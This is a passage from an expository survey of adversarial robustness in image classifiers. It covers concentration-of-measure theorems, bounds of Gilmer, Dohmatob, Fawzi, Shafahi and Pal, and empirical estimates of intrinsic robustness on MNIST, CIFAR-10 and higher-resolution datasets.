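The general theorem comes from *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018), which states it in terms of sets that hold at least half the probability. Let $a(b) = 1 - h(1/2, b)$, the largest share of the data that can lie farther than $b$ from such a set. If the error rate is greater than $a(b_1)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error. Otherwise, at least half would lie farther than $b_1$ from every error, and the error rate could be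 at most $a(b_1)$. Since the inputs within $b_1$ of an error hold more than half the probability, expanding that set by a further $b_2$ covers all but at most a share $a(b_2)$ of the inputs.

This version needs only a bound on the growth, not an isoperimetric inequality. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for many spaces where the slowest-growing shape is unknown, but the resulting distances are somewhat larger than the exact ones.

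### Distributions with fast growth

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the theorem to what mathematicians call normal Lévy families. These are sequences of spaces of increasing dimension $n$ in which

$$a(b) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}$$

for fixed constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, with distances scaled so that typical points stay about the same distance apart. For most inputs in such a space to be farther than $b$ from any error, the error rate can be at most $k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}$, which shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

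The sphere, the normal distribution and the uniform distributions on a solid cube or ball belong to such families. So do random rotations, random permutations, and lists of independent components when distance is the number of components that differ. The table compares four cases at an error rate of 1%, for large $n$. The figure for the cube is an upper limit from an inequality that Shafahi and colleagues prove.

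| Data | Distance within which half of all inputs have an error | Typical distance between two inputs | Ratio for $n$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the unit sphere | $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.41 | 1.6% |
| Standard normal | 2.33 | $1.41\sqrt{n}$ | 1.6% |
| Uniform on the unit cube | 0.93 | $0.41\sqrt{n}$ | 2.3% |
| Uniform strings of $n$ bits | $1.16\sqrt{n}$ flips | $0.5n$ flips | 2.3% |

The distance to an error always falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ relative to the distance between inputs, where $n$ is the dimension. The absolute distance can shrink, stay constant or grow with $n$, depending on the units.

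### Bit strings

A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a model is wrong on every string with fewer than about 4,884 ones, which is 1% of all strings. An attacker starting from a typical string, with around 5,000 ones, has to change about 116 of them to zeros to reach an error.

No other error set of the same size does better. Harper proved in 1966 that the sets that grow most slowly are Hamming balls, which contain all the strings within some number of flips of a given string. (The error set above is a Hamming ball around the string of all zeros.) Diochnos and colleagues used a refinement of this theorem to show that half of all strings lie within about

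$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \Phi^{-1}(0.01)}{2}\sqrt{n} \approx 1.16\sqrt{n}$$

flips of an error when $n$ is large, and within $1.52\sqrt{n}$ flips for every $n$. Doubling the large-$n$ distance to about 233 flips reaches 99% of strings. For 10,000 bits, 116 flips changes 1.2% of the string. For 100 bits the limit is about 12 flips, or 12%, and for a million bits it is 0.12%.

Errors can be much closer than this limit. In the earlier example, where two rules disagree on one string in a thousand, an error is about 5 flips away, however long the string is. For strings of 10,000 bits, the limit at that error rate is about 155 flips.

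The argument also holds if the bits are biased or replaced by other kinds of components, as long as the components are independent. If the error rate is 1%, a bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues take from the mathematician Michel Talagrand implies that an attacker can reach an error from half of all inputs by changing at most $2.30\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ components. Pixels are far from independent, so the bound doesn't apply directly to photographs.

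A training set of independently drawn examples does meet the condition. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm produces a bad model from 1% of all possible training sets of 10,000 examples. The theorem implies that an attacker who sees the whole training set can raise that share to 99% by replacing about 300 examples with correctly labeled ones.

These results prove only that a nearby error exists. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find one in polynomial time if the components are independent and the error rate is at least one over some fixed power of $n$. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a power of $n$.

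### Fast growth within each class

The two concentric spheres combined don't have fast growth. The inner sphere holds half the data, and expanding it by less than 0.3 adds no part of the outer sphere, so $h(1/2, \varepsilon)$ stays at one half for every ε below 0.3. The general theorem, applied to the whole dataset, can therefore guarantee nearby errors for at most half of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each sphere separately.

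Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, made the same move for a wide range of data, by requiring fast growth only within a class. The condition is a transport inequality. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of one class and $\nu$ any other distribution. $W_2(\nu, \mu)$ is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$ in the most efficient way, and $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)$, the relative entropy, measures how much $\nu$ differs from $\mu$ in the probabilities it assigns. The class must satisfy

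$$W_2(\nu, \mu) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)} \quad \text{for every } \nu,$$

where σ is a constant that acts as the noise level of the class. For a normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most.

To see why this brings errors close, let $\nu$ be the class distribution restricted to the inputs that the model gets wrong. Its relative entropy is $\ln(1/\mathrm{err})$, where err is the error rate on the class. Turning $\mu$ into $\nu$ moves every input into the error set, so the average distance travelled is at least the average distance to an error. This gives

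$$d(E) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mathrm{err})}.$$

Dohmatob's longer proof adds a small constant to this average but also shows that few inputs are much farther away. On the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, σ is about 0.045, so at an error rate of 1% the right-hand side is 0.136, compared with the exact limit of 0.104.

Spheres and other positively curved surfaces satisfy the transport inequality, as do many distributions with a single smooth peak. A class also satisfies it if a smooth function can produce the class from normally distributed noise. Like the sphere theorem, this theorem gives no limit for a class that the model classifies perfectly, even if the model makes mistakes on other classes.

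### Images made from noise

Other theorems don't require the classifier to make any errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a function $g$, called a generator, turns a list $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal values into an image. The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest case, moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then

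$$\mathbb{P}[\text{an image within } \eta \text{ gets a different label}] \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\, e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

At η = $2L$ the right-hand side is 0.83. With two equally common labels, a sharper form of the bound gives 0.95.

The proof works with the lists of normal values instead of the images. For any given label, the set of lists that receive a different label has at least half the probability. By the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution, most lists are therefore within a distance of about 2 of that set. The generator stretches this distance by at most a factor of $L$.

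Whether $2L$ is a small change depends on $d$, the number of normal values. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical length is about $\sqrt{d}$. If $L$ is 1, the change is 20% of an image's typical length when $d$ is 100, and 2% when $d$ is 10,000.

The altered image in this theorem is also one that the generator can produce, so the change stays on the data manifold. Fawzi and colleagues also show how to extend robustness on the manifold to changes that leave it, by replacing each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce and then classifying that image. By the triangle inequality, if no change of up to size $r$ along the manifold alters the label, then with this replacement step no change smaller than $r/2$ in any direction alters it. The 1.15 rule in effect picks the nearer sphere, so it withstands changes of up to half the gap between the spheres, which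 is the same factor of two.

The smoothness assumption also restricts how the classes can be arranged. A continuous generator can't leave a gap between them, because gradually changing a list of numbers that produces a cat into one that produces a dog gives a continuous series of images from one to the other. The theorem allows generators that jump, but it then gives no guarantee for changes smaller than the jump.

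For example, one can generate the two spheres by dividing a Gaussian random vector by its length, then using the sign of one extra Gaussian value to choose a radius of 1.0 or 1.3. A tiny change in the extra value can flip its sign and move the output by 0.3, so the theorem gives no guarantee below 0.3.

### Classes that fill a cube

Shafahi and colleagues make no assumption about how the images arose. They treat an image as a point in the $n$-dimensional unit cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each pixel value. Each class has a probability density, which must have an upper limit $U$. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U = 1$, and one that fills half of the cube evenly has $U = 2$. If the classifier gives a class at most half of the cube, a random member of the class is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at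 least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The published formula has $2\pi\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent. This seems to be a mistake, because the formula doesn't follow from the inequality before it and is false for some sets.

For two classes that each fill half of the cube evenly, the bound is 98.6% at ε = 1. With the 3,072 pixel values of a 32 by 32 colour image, two random points in the cube are about 23 apart.

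The guarantee depends heavily on $U$. Suppose a class fills a cube with sides of length 0.1. Its density is then $10^n$, and the bound is above zero only for changes larger than about $0.86\sqrt{n}$. The diagonal of the unit cube is only $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound is useless for this class.

If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, the density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues respond that adding a little random noise to every pixel makes it finite. But the density may still be enormous. If the data vary along only half of the coordinates and the noise shifts the others by up to 0.05, $U$ is at least $10^{n/2}$, and the bound still gives no information about changes smaller than about $0.6\sqrt{n}$.

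High dimension alone therefore doesn't make data vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with enlarged handwritten digits, in which a $b$-by-$b$ block of identical pixels replaces each original pixel. One can classify an enlarged image by averaging each block and passing the result to a classifier for the original images. Averaging shrinks any change by at least a factor of $b$, so if the original classifier withstands changes of size $\varepsilon$, the new one withstands changes of size $b\varepsilon$. As vectors, the enlarged images are also $b$ times as long as the originals, so the best possible robustness relative to vector length is the same at every resolution.

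The distance measure also matters. The cube bound is no stronger for ℓ∞ distance than for ℓ2 distance, which makes it weak for ℓ∞, since no pixel can change by more than 1. Dohmatob claims a much stronger ℓ∞ result, in which the distance to an error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ even for standard normal data. This can't be right in general. If a model is wrong whenever the first coordinate is above 2.33, its error rate is 1%. Reaching an error requires raising that coordinate above 2.33, so the average ℓ∞ distance to an error is about 2.33 in any number of dimensions.

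### Is a changed answer a mistake?

The theorems for perfect classifiers use definitions of an adversarial example that don't depend on the true label of the altered input. Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, and Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition.

Consider random images of 3,072 independent pixels, each with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call an image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. A classifier that computes the average never gives a wrong answer. But the average of a random image is usually within about 0.005 of 0.5, so a slight brightening or darkening changes its class. The mean ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary is 0.23, while two random images are about 23 apart. This perfect classifier is therefore highly vulnerable by the standards of both theorems.

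When a small change to an input changes the classifier's answer, the classifier is at fault only if the true label stays the same. People usually assume that it does for photographs. But the theorems apply to every way of assigning labels, including human judgement. If photographs came from a smooth generator with very many independent inputs, most of them would be a small change away from a photograph that people would label differently.

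Fawzi and colleagues themselves argue that if human vision withstands small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. In that case, their theorem is better evidence against this model of natural images than for a weakness in neural networks.

Under the same assumptions, an imperfect classifier also makes real mistakes close to most images. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the set of lists that lead to errors, just as it does to the set of lists with a given label. With an error rate of 1%, half of all images are within $2.33L$ of a misclassified one. Gilmer and colleagues make the same argument for a different distribution, the concentric spheres.

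### Localised data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They use the corrupted-instance definition, under which a robust classifier must still give the original label after any change of ℓ2 size up to ε, for all but a share δ of inputs. They prove that if such a classifier exists, at least one class has all but a share δ of its probability in a region of volume at most $Ce^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

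Pal and colleagues call a class "concentrated" if it puts nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the input space. "Localised" is a clearer word, because concentration of measure is a different property that describes how the probability is arranged within the class. A class can have both properties.

The proof shrinks a region instead of expanding one. Suppose all the data lie inside a ball of radius 1, and let $A$ be the region that the classifier labels "cat". A cat image withstands every change of size ε only if it is at least ε inside the edge of $A$. Call this inner part $A^{-\varepsilon}$. Adding a ball of radius ε around each of its points gives a set that still fits inside $A$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower limit on the volume of such a combined set, and here it implies

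$$\mathrm{Vol}(A^{-\varepsilon}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

In 500 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the inner part has at most about $10^{-23}$ of the region's volume, and nearly all the cats must be in it.

This condition is weaker than it sounds. The theorem assumes that no allowed change can move an input out of the unit ball, so all the data must lie in a ball of radius $1-\varepsilon$. This smaller ball already has only $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the unit ball's volume, regardless of the classifier. The theorem also shows that the class must take up an equally small share of the region with the same label.

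For robustness, the classes have to be separate as well as localised, because two localised classes can occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues assume that each class $k$ has all but a share δ of its probability in a set $S_k$, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then withstands every change of size up to ε on all but a share δ + γ of inputs.

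The classifier gives the label $k$ to every point within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ and not within $\varepsilon$ of another class's set. If an input in $S_k$ is more than $2\varepsilon$ from the other sets, a change of at most $\varepsilon$ leaves it within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ and more than $\varepsilon$ from the others, so its label stays the same. This proof uses only the distances between the sets, not their volumes.

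The sets may even cross. In another of their examples, each class fills a very thin slab through the middle of a high-dimensional cube, and the two slabs cross at right angles. Only inputs near the crossing are at risk, and for changes of up to 0.01 they make up about 2% of the data in any number of dimensions.

### An example on the sphere

Pal and colleagues also construct an example in which the earlier bound fails completely. Both classes lie on one unit sphere, with distances measured along its surface. Points in the first class, "near", lie within 0.1 of a chosen point $P$. Their distance from $P$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, so their density rises steeply towards $P$. The second class, "far", is uniform over the rest of the sphere.

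For data on a sphere, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where $V$ is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. The density of the near class is infinite at $P$, so the bound is empty. The infinite peak isn't essential to this. If the near class were uniform over the same patch in 500 dimensions, $V$ would be more than $10^{500}$, and the bound would still be empty for every change below about 2.1, or 120 degrees around the sphere.

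Pal and colleagues cut off the patch with a flat plane and classify everything on it as "near". A change of size ε can move a near-class input across this boundary only if the input starts within ε of the edge. Such inputs make up a share $10\varepsilon$ of the class, or 10% for ε = 0.01. In high dimensions, almost no far-class inputs are close enough to cross.

Moving the boundary outwards from 0.1 to 0.8 from $P$ gives a better classifier. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the far class is around 1.57 from $P$, a quarter of the way around the sphere. The new boundary misclassifies the far inputs between 0.1 and 0.8 from $P$, but these make up only about $3 \times 10^{-74}$ of the class. No change of up to 0.6 can take a near input across the new boundary, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 far inputs can be taken across it by such a change.

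The far class is uniform over almost the whole sphere, so the theorem of Gilmer et al. applies to it with little change. The classifier's errors form a cap around $P$, which keeps them as far as possible from other points. A typical far input is about 0.77 from the cap. This is consistent with the theorem, because its upper limit on the distance is also large when the error rate is this small.

### Why the theorems agree about the two spheres

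The two concentric spheres are an extreme case of localised data. A sphere's surface has no volume, so the data has infinite density, which makes the cube bound vacuous. The spheres are also 0.3 apart, so the construction of Pal and colleagues gives a classifier that, like the 1.15 rule, withstands every change smaller than 0.15. This gap also makes the generator bound vacuous for changes below 0.3.

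Within each sphere, however, the probability is spread evenly and a set grows quickly when nearby points are added to it, so the limit that Gilmer and colleagues proved still applies to every classifier that makes errors there. A robust classifier can exist without weakening this limit, because it must make few or no errors on this data.

For most points on the inner sphere to be more than 0.14 from any error on that sphere, the error rate must be below about 0.4% in 500 dimensions and below about $10^{-213}$ in 50,000 dimensions. The 1.15 rule meets both requirements because it makes no errors.

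## Do real images meet the argument's assumptions?

The best-studied image collections do not meet the argument's assumptions. The argument works only if every set containing, say, 1% of the data lies close to most of the rest. Among handwritten digits and small photographs, researchers have found sets of about that size that are far from most other images. A model could therefore be wrong on 1% or 5% of these images without having errors near most of the others. Larger images fit the assumptions even less well, yet networks trained on them are easier to attack by one common measure.

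### A half-space of handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues made the first check, on the 784-pixel digits of MNIST. They looked for a set that contains 1% of the images and is as far as possible from the rest. On a sphere the best such set is a cap, so they tried half-spaces (all the points on one side of a plane).

On a sphere, the data vary equally in every direction, so all half-spaces of a given size are equally far from the other points. MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, and about 100 of its 784 directions account for most of the variation. Gilmer and colleagues chose the direction of greatest variation, moved a plane along it until 1% of the training images lay beyond it, and then measured the result on the test images.

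| Error set | Share of images | Average ℓ2 distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space in the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space in a direction of low variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | about 5.0 |

Two random MNIST images are typically about 10 apart, so 6.59 is a large distance. If the digits were spread evenly over a 784-dimensional sphere with the same typical distance between points, the average distance from a digit to any set containing 1% of them would be at most about 0.6. Even the ordinary network's errors are farther away than that.

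A theorem like the one for the sphere would have to cover every set that holds 1% of the images, including this half-space. It therefore couldn't limit the average distance to anything less than 6.59. The ordinary network's errors are five times closer, so its error rate alone can't explain why they are so close. The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors, and they are almost four times as far away. (Both distances come from attacks, so the true ones may be somewhat smaller.)

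The low-variation half-space holds a hundredth as many images as the other half-space but is about 80 times closer to a typical image. So on MNIST, the position of the errors can matter far more than their number.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that models could become more robust on MNIST before their error rate had to fall. They also pointed out that no machine-learning model has this half-space as its error set. A theorem that made assumptions about the model's decision boundary might give a tighter limit.

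### Searching for slow-growing error sets

An average distance doesn't show how many images are close to an error. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, therefore estimated intrinsic robustness. This is the largest share of inputs that any classifier with an error rate of at least α could keep farther than ε from its errors. In terms of the concentration function $h$, it is

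$$\mathrm{Rob}(\alpha, \varepsilon) = 1 - h(\alpha, \varepsilon).$$

Calculating $h$ exactly would mean checking every possible error set against a distribution that nobody can write down. Mahloujifar and colleagues used a sample of images in place of the distribution and searched only among sets built from simple shapes. They chose each set on training images and measured its growth on test images. With more flexible shapes, a search can find a set that grows slowly on the training images but quickly on new ones, as happened when they tried sets defined by a neural network.

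Apart from sampling error, any set the search finds gives an upper bound on $h$ and a lower bound on intrinsic robustness, so a better search can only raise the estimate of robustness.

Their main results are for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, so each colour value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. An error set that grows slowly should avoid dense groups of similar images, because expanding it would quickly take in a whole group. So they found the densest images, sorted them into 40 clusters, covered each cluster with a box and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. This set held 5.94% of the test images before expansion and 18.13% after expansion by 8/255, giving an intrinsic robustness of about 82%.

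The best-known adversarially trained model of the time, by Madry and colleagues, had a higher error rate of 12.70%, and attacks of this size succeeded on 52.96% of images. For a fairer comparison, Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with a larger error set, which held 14.22% of the images and grew to 29.21% when expanded by the attack size. At that error rate, the geometry of the data accounts for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points.

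On MNIST, the model seemed close to the limit. Changes of up to 0.3 per pixel fooled it on 10.70% of images, and the best set the search found grew to 8.28%.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) showed in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that the search with boxes had missed much better sets. They compared it with their own half-space method on artificial data with a known answer, where each data point consists of 784 independent standard normal values. If an error set holds 5% of such data, and each value can change by up to 1, the expanded set must hold at least 25.95%. The half-space method found a set that grew to 26.37%, while the best set from the box method grew to 89.75%.

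The half-space method looks for a direction in which the images vary a great deal but small changes to the pixels have little effect. For ℓ∞ changes, the effect is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights that define the direction. The search starts from the main directions of variation in the data and adjusts their weights. It found much slower-growing sets on CIFAR-10 too:

| Largest change to any colour value | Error set found with boxes, before and after expansion | Error set found with half-spaces, before and after expansion |
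|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

At 8/255, the estimate of intrinsic robustness rises from about 82% to 93.7%. A classifier with a 5% error rate can't exceed 95%, so the geometry of CIFAR-10 imposes almost no further limit. The same is true of MNIST, where a set holding 1.25% of the images grew only to 1.75% at a change of 0.3. The model by Madry and colleagues was therefore not close to the limit.

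Photographs allow such sets. Suppose a model is wrong on every image whose average pixel value is above some threshold. A change of up to 8/255 per pixel raises the average by at most about 0.03, so only images that close to the threshold can reach it. Because photographs differ greatly in overall brightness, most are much farther away. In images made of 3,072 independent random pixel values, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so a shift of 0.03 would take nearly every image across a threshold that 1% of images exceed.

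Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Salvatore and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of natural images at about 10 or about 24, depending on the method. On a sphere with 24 dimensions, an error set covering 1% of the surface can be almost half a radius away from a typical point. Natural images don't lie on such a sphere, but the comparison suggests that the sphere argument would be weak even if applied only along the data manifold.

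### Would a trained model make those errors?

These searches find sets of images, not classifiers. Turning a set into a classifier would require labelling every image outside it correctly and every image inside it incorrectly. Prescott and colleagues note that this requires knowing the true labels, and that the resulting classifier may or may not be learnable. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a network that is wrong on all of the brightest 5% of photographs and right on all the rest.

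Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, made this objection precise. They proved that when two classes form normally distributed clouds of points, the slowest-growing error set is a half-space on the side of one cloud facing away from the other. The points there are the easiest to classify, since all their neighbours have the same label. A trained model is much more likely to make its errors between the clouds.

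They therefore searched only for error sets where people are unsure of the labels. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

$$1 - p_{\text{assigned}} + p_{\text{other}},$$

where $p_{\text{assigned}}$ is the share of people who choose the dataset's label and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share who choose the most popular alternative. If 60% of people call an image a cat, as the dataset does, and 30% call it a dog, the score is 0.7. A score of 0 means that everyone agrees with the dataset, and a score of 2 means that everyone agrees on a different label.

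The scores came from CIFAR-10H, which records many people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that more than a third of the images don't have a single agreed label. The disagreement is usually slight, though, and more than 80% of images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust models got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

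Zhang and Evans required the error set to have an average score of at least 0.17. For models with at least 8% error and changes of up to 8/255, this lowered the estimate of intrinsic robustness from 90% to about 82%. The best model of the time reached 66%. At an error rate of 5%, the requirement lowered the estimate less, from 92.4% to 91.0%. It had more effect for larger changes, lowering the estimate from 87.9% to 83.8% at 16/255.

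These estimates probably still overstate what training can achieve. The requirement applies only to the average, so an error set can meet it by combining a few mislabelled images with many easy ones. If 10% of the images in a set score 1.7 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.17. A trained model is unlikely to fail on exactly those images.

Label uncertainty also explains only some of the errors that attacks cause. Zhang and Evans tested a model that withstood attack on 59.5% of images. When they left out the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, that figure rose to 60.4%. This implies that attacks had succeeded on roughly 85% of the images left out, compared with about 40% of all images. But the images left out accounted for only about 4% of the successful attacks.

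Models have improved somewhat since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that the best earlier result was just over 70%, and they beat it with their own model. That model was still first on the main public ranking for CIFAR-10 when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* appeared in June 2026. They also estimated that people would score only about 90% on attacked images, because some of the changed images no longer match their original labels. So at 8/255, the assumption that small changes preserve the true label is not quite right for CIFAR-10.

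### How far apart are the classes?

A robust classifier can also exist because the classes are far apart, as the two spheres are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet (a large photograph collection).

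| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Typical attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The table leaves out a few bad examples. In SVHN, one image appeared twice with different labels and another was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

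Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class makes no errors and withstands every change smaller than $r$. The 1.15 rule does the same on the spheres. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between classes is 0.106, or 27/255, which is more than three times the usual attack size.

However, the theorem is about all the images a distribution can produce, and the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that even if images from different classes can be very close, such pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets apart from the bad examples.

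That argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any sample of high-dimensional data will pass this test. In a sample of 60,000 of the random "bright" and "dark" images of 3,072 independent pixels, any two images would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one pixel. The classes would seem far apart, but changing every pixel by about 0.005 is typically enough to turn a dark image into a bright one. The slow-growing half-spaces are better evidence that photographs are different, since they can't exist when pixels are independent.

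### What happens at higher resolution?

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the theorems become stronger as the number of dimensions grows. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, from June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether larger images come closer to the assumptions. They shrank the same photographs to several sizes, so that the content stayed the same while the number of pixels changed. They used three datasets:

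- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator

They first estimated how localised each class is, meaning how small a region holds nearly all its images. They drew a box around all the images in a class, with its sides along the class's main directions of variation, and calculated

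$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values. A class that fills the whole unit cube has a λ of 0. In general, $e^{-\lambda}$ is the average length of the box's sides (the geometric mean), so a higher λ means a more localised class.

| Dataset | Average class, 32×32 | Average class, 96×96 | Whole dataset, 32×32 | Whole dataset, 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
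| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the average side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 as the resolution rises. The cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues is useless for classes this localised. Even with a λ of 0.80, it applies only to changes that alter a typical pixel value by at least half the range from black to white. In the study's attacks, changes of less than 7% of that range succeeded on 90% of images.

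The exact values of λ are much less certain than this conclusion. A 96×96 image has 27,648 pixel values, and a box has no volume unless the class contains more images than that. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed them to make at least 30,000. These copies vary much less than new photographs would, which makes the box too small. The number of images also stayed about the same while the number of dimensions rose ninefold. For normally distributed data, this alone would raise λ by nearly 0.4, a small part of the increase in the table. In the other direction, a box includes many corners that contain no images, so it can be much larger than the region the class occupies.

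Localised classes aren't necessarily separate, either. The whole-dataset columns show that most of the localisation is common to all the classes, which occupy much the same small part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure separation, and they consider measuring it generally intractable for real images.

### Attacks on 192 networks

They then tested how easy the images were to attack at 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400. For each dataset and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways, for 192 networks in total. The four ways were ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean up the image first, one using JPEG compression and the other using AI noise removal.

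They measured each attack by its mean squared distortion, which is the squared change averaged over all pixel values. For each network, they found the distortion at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this distortion for the most robust network at each size. The last two columns convert it to total ℓ2 distance by multiplying it by the number of pixel values and taking the square root.

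| Dataset | Mean squared distortion, 64×64 | Mean squared distortion, 400×400 | Reduction | ℓ2 distance, 64×64 | ℓ2 distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | $7.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 23 times | 0.9 | 1.2 |

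The distortion per pixel value fell by a factor of 6 to 23, so the changes became harder to see. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, and the total distance to a successful attack increased. So whether the larger images are "easier to attack" depends on the measure. If the classes had filled the cube evenly, the limit on the total distance would have stayed constant and the limit on the mean squared distortion would have fallen 39-fold. The most robust networks did better than that.

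Some of the others did worse. On ResynthDB, the distortion needed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a standard image network) fell by a factor of about 235, so the total distance fell too.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. These needed 2 to 4 times the mean squared distortion of ordinary attacks on average, and 3 to 6.5 times for the hardest target label. The extra distortion mostly shrank as resolution rose. They proved that the relative difference in distortion disappears in very high dimensions if each class's density stays below a fixed limit as the dimension grows, but their measurements of localisation suggest that real images don't meet this condition.

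They leave open whether the greater vulnerability per pixel comes from geometry, the data or the networks. Extra pixels alone can't cause it. As with the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues, a classifier could average each 400×400 image down to 64×64 and pass the result to a low-resolution network. An attacker would then need at least as much mean squared distortion to fool this classifier as to fool the low-resolution network alone. The classifier might be less accurate on ordinary images, since the networks trained on small images usually were, but it would avoid the loss of robustness in the table.

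## Why do image classifiers stay vulnerable if their data allow robustness?

Ordinary training rewards a network for labelling its training images correctly, which it can do even with a decision boundary very close to them. Researchers disagree about why the boundary ends up so close when the data leave room to move it away. The geometric argument can still explain part of this when applied to noisy copies of each image instead of the images themselves, but it assumes the model's errors and does not explain them. Some other explanations account for those errors and so complement the geometric argument, while others compete with it by giving a different reason for the nearby boundary.

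### Errors in noisy copies

In 2019 Gilmer returned to the problem with Nicolas Ford, Nicholas Carlini and Ekin Cubuk in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They study noisy copies of one photograph, whose distribution is easy to specify, unlike that of photographs in general. They add an independent normal value with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and measure the share μ of the copies that a model gets wrong, assuming that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged.

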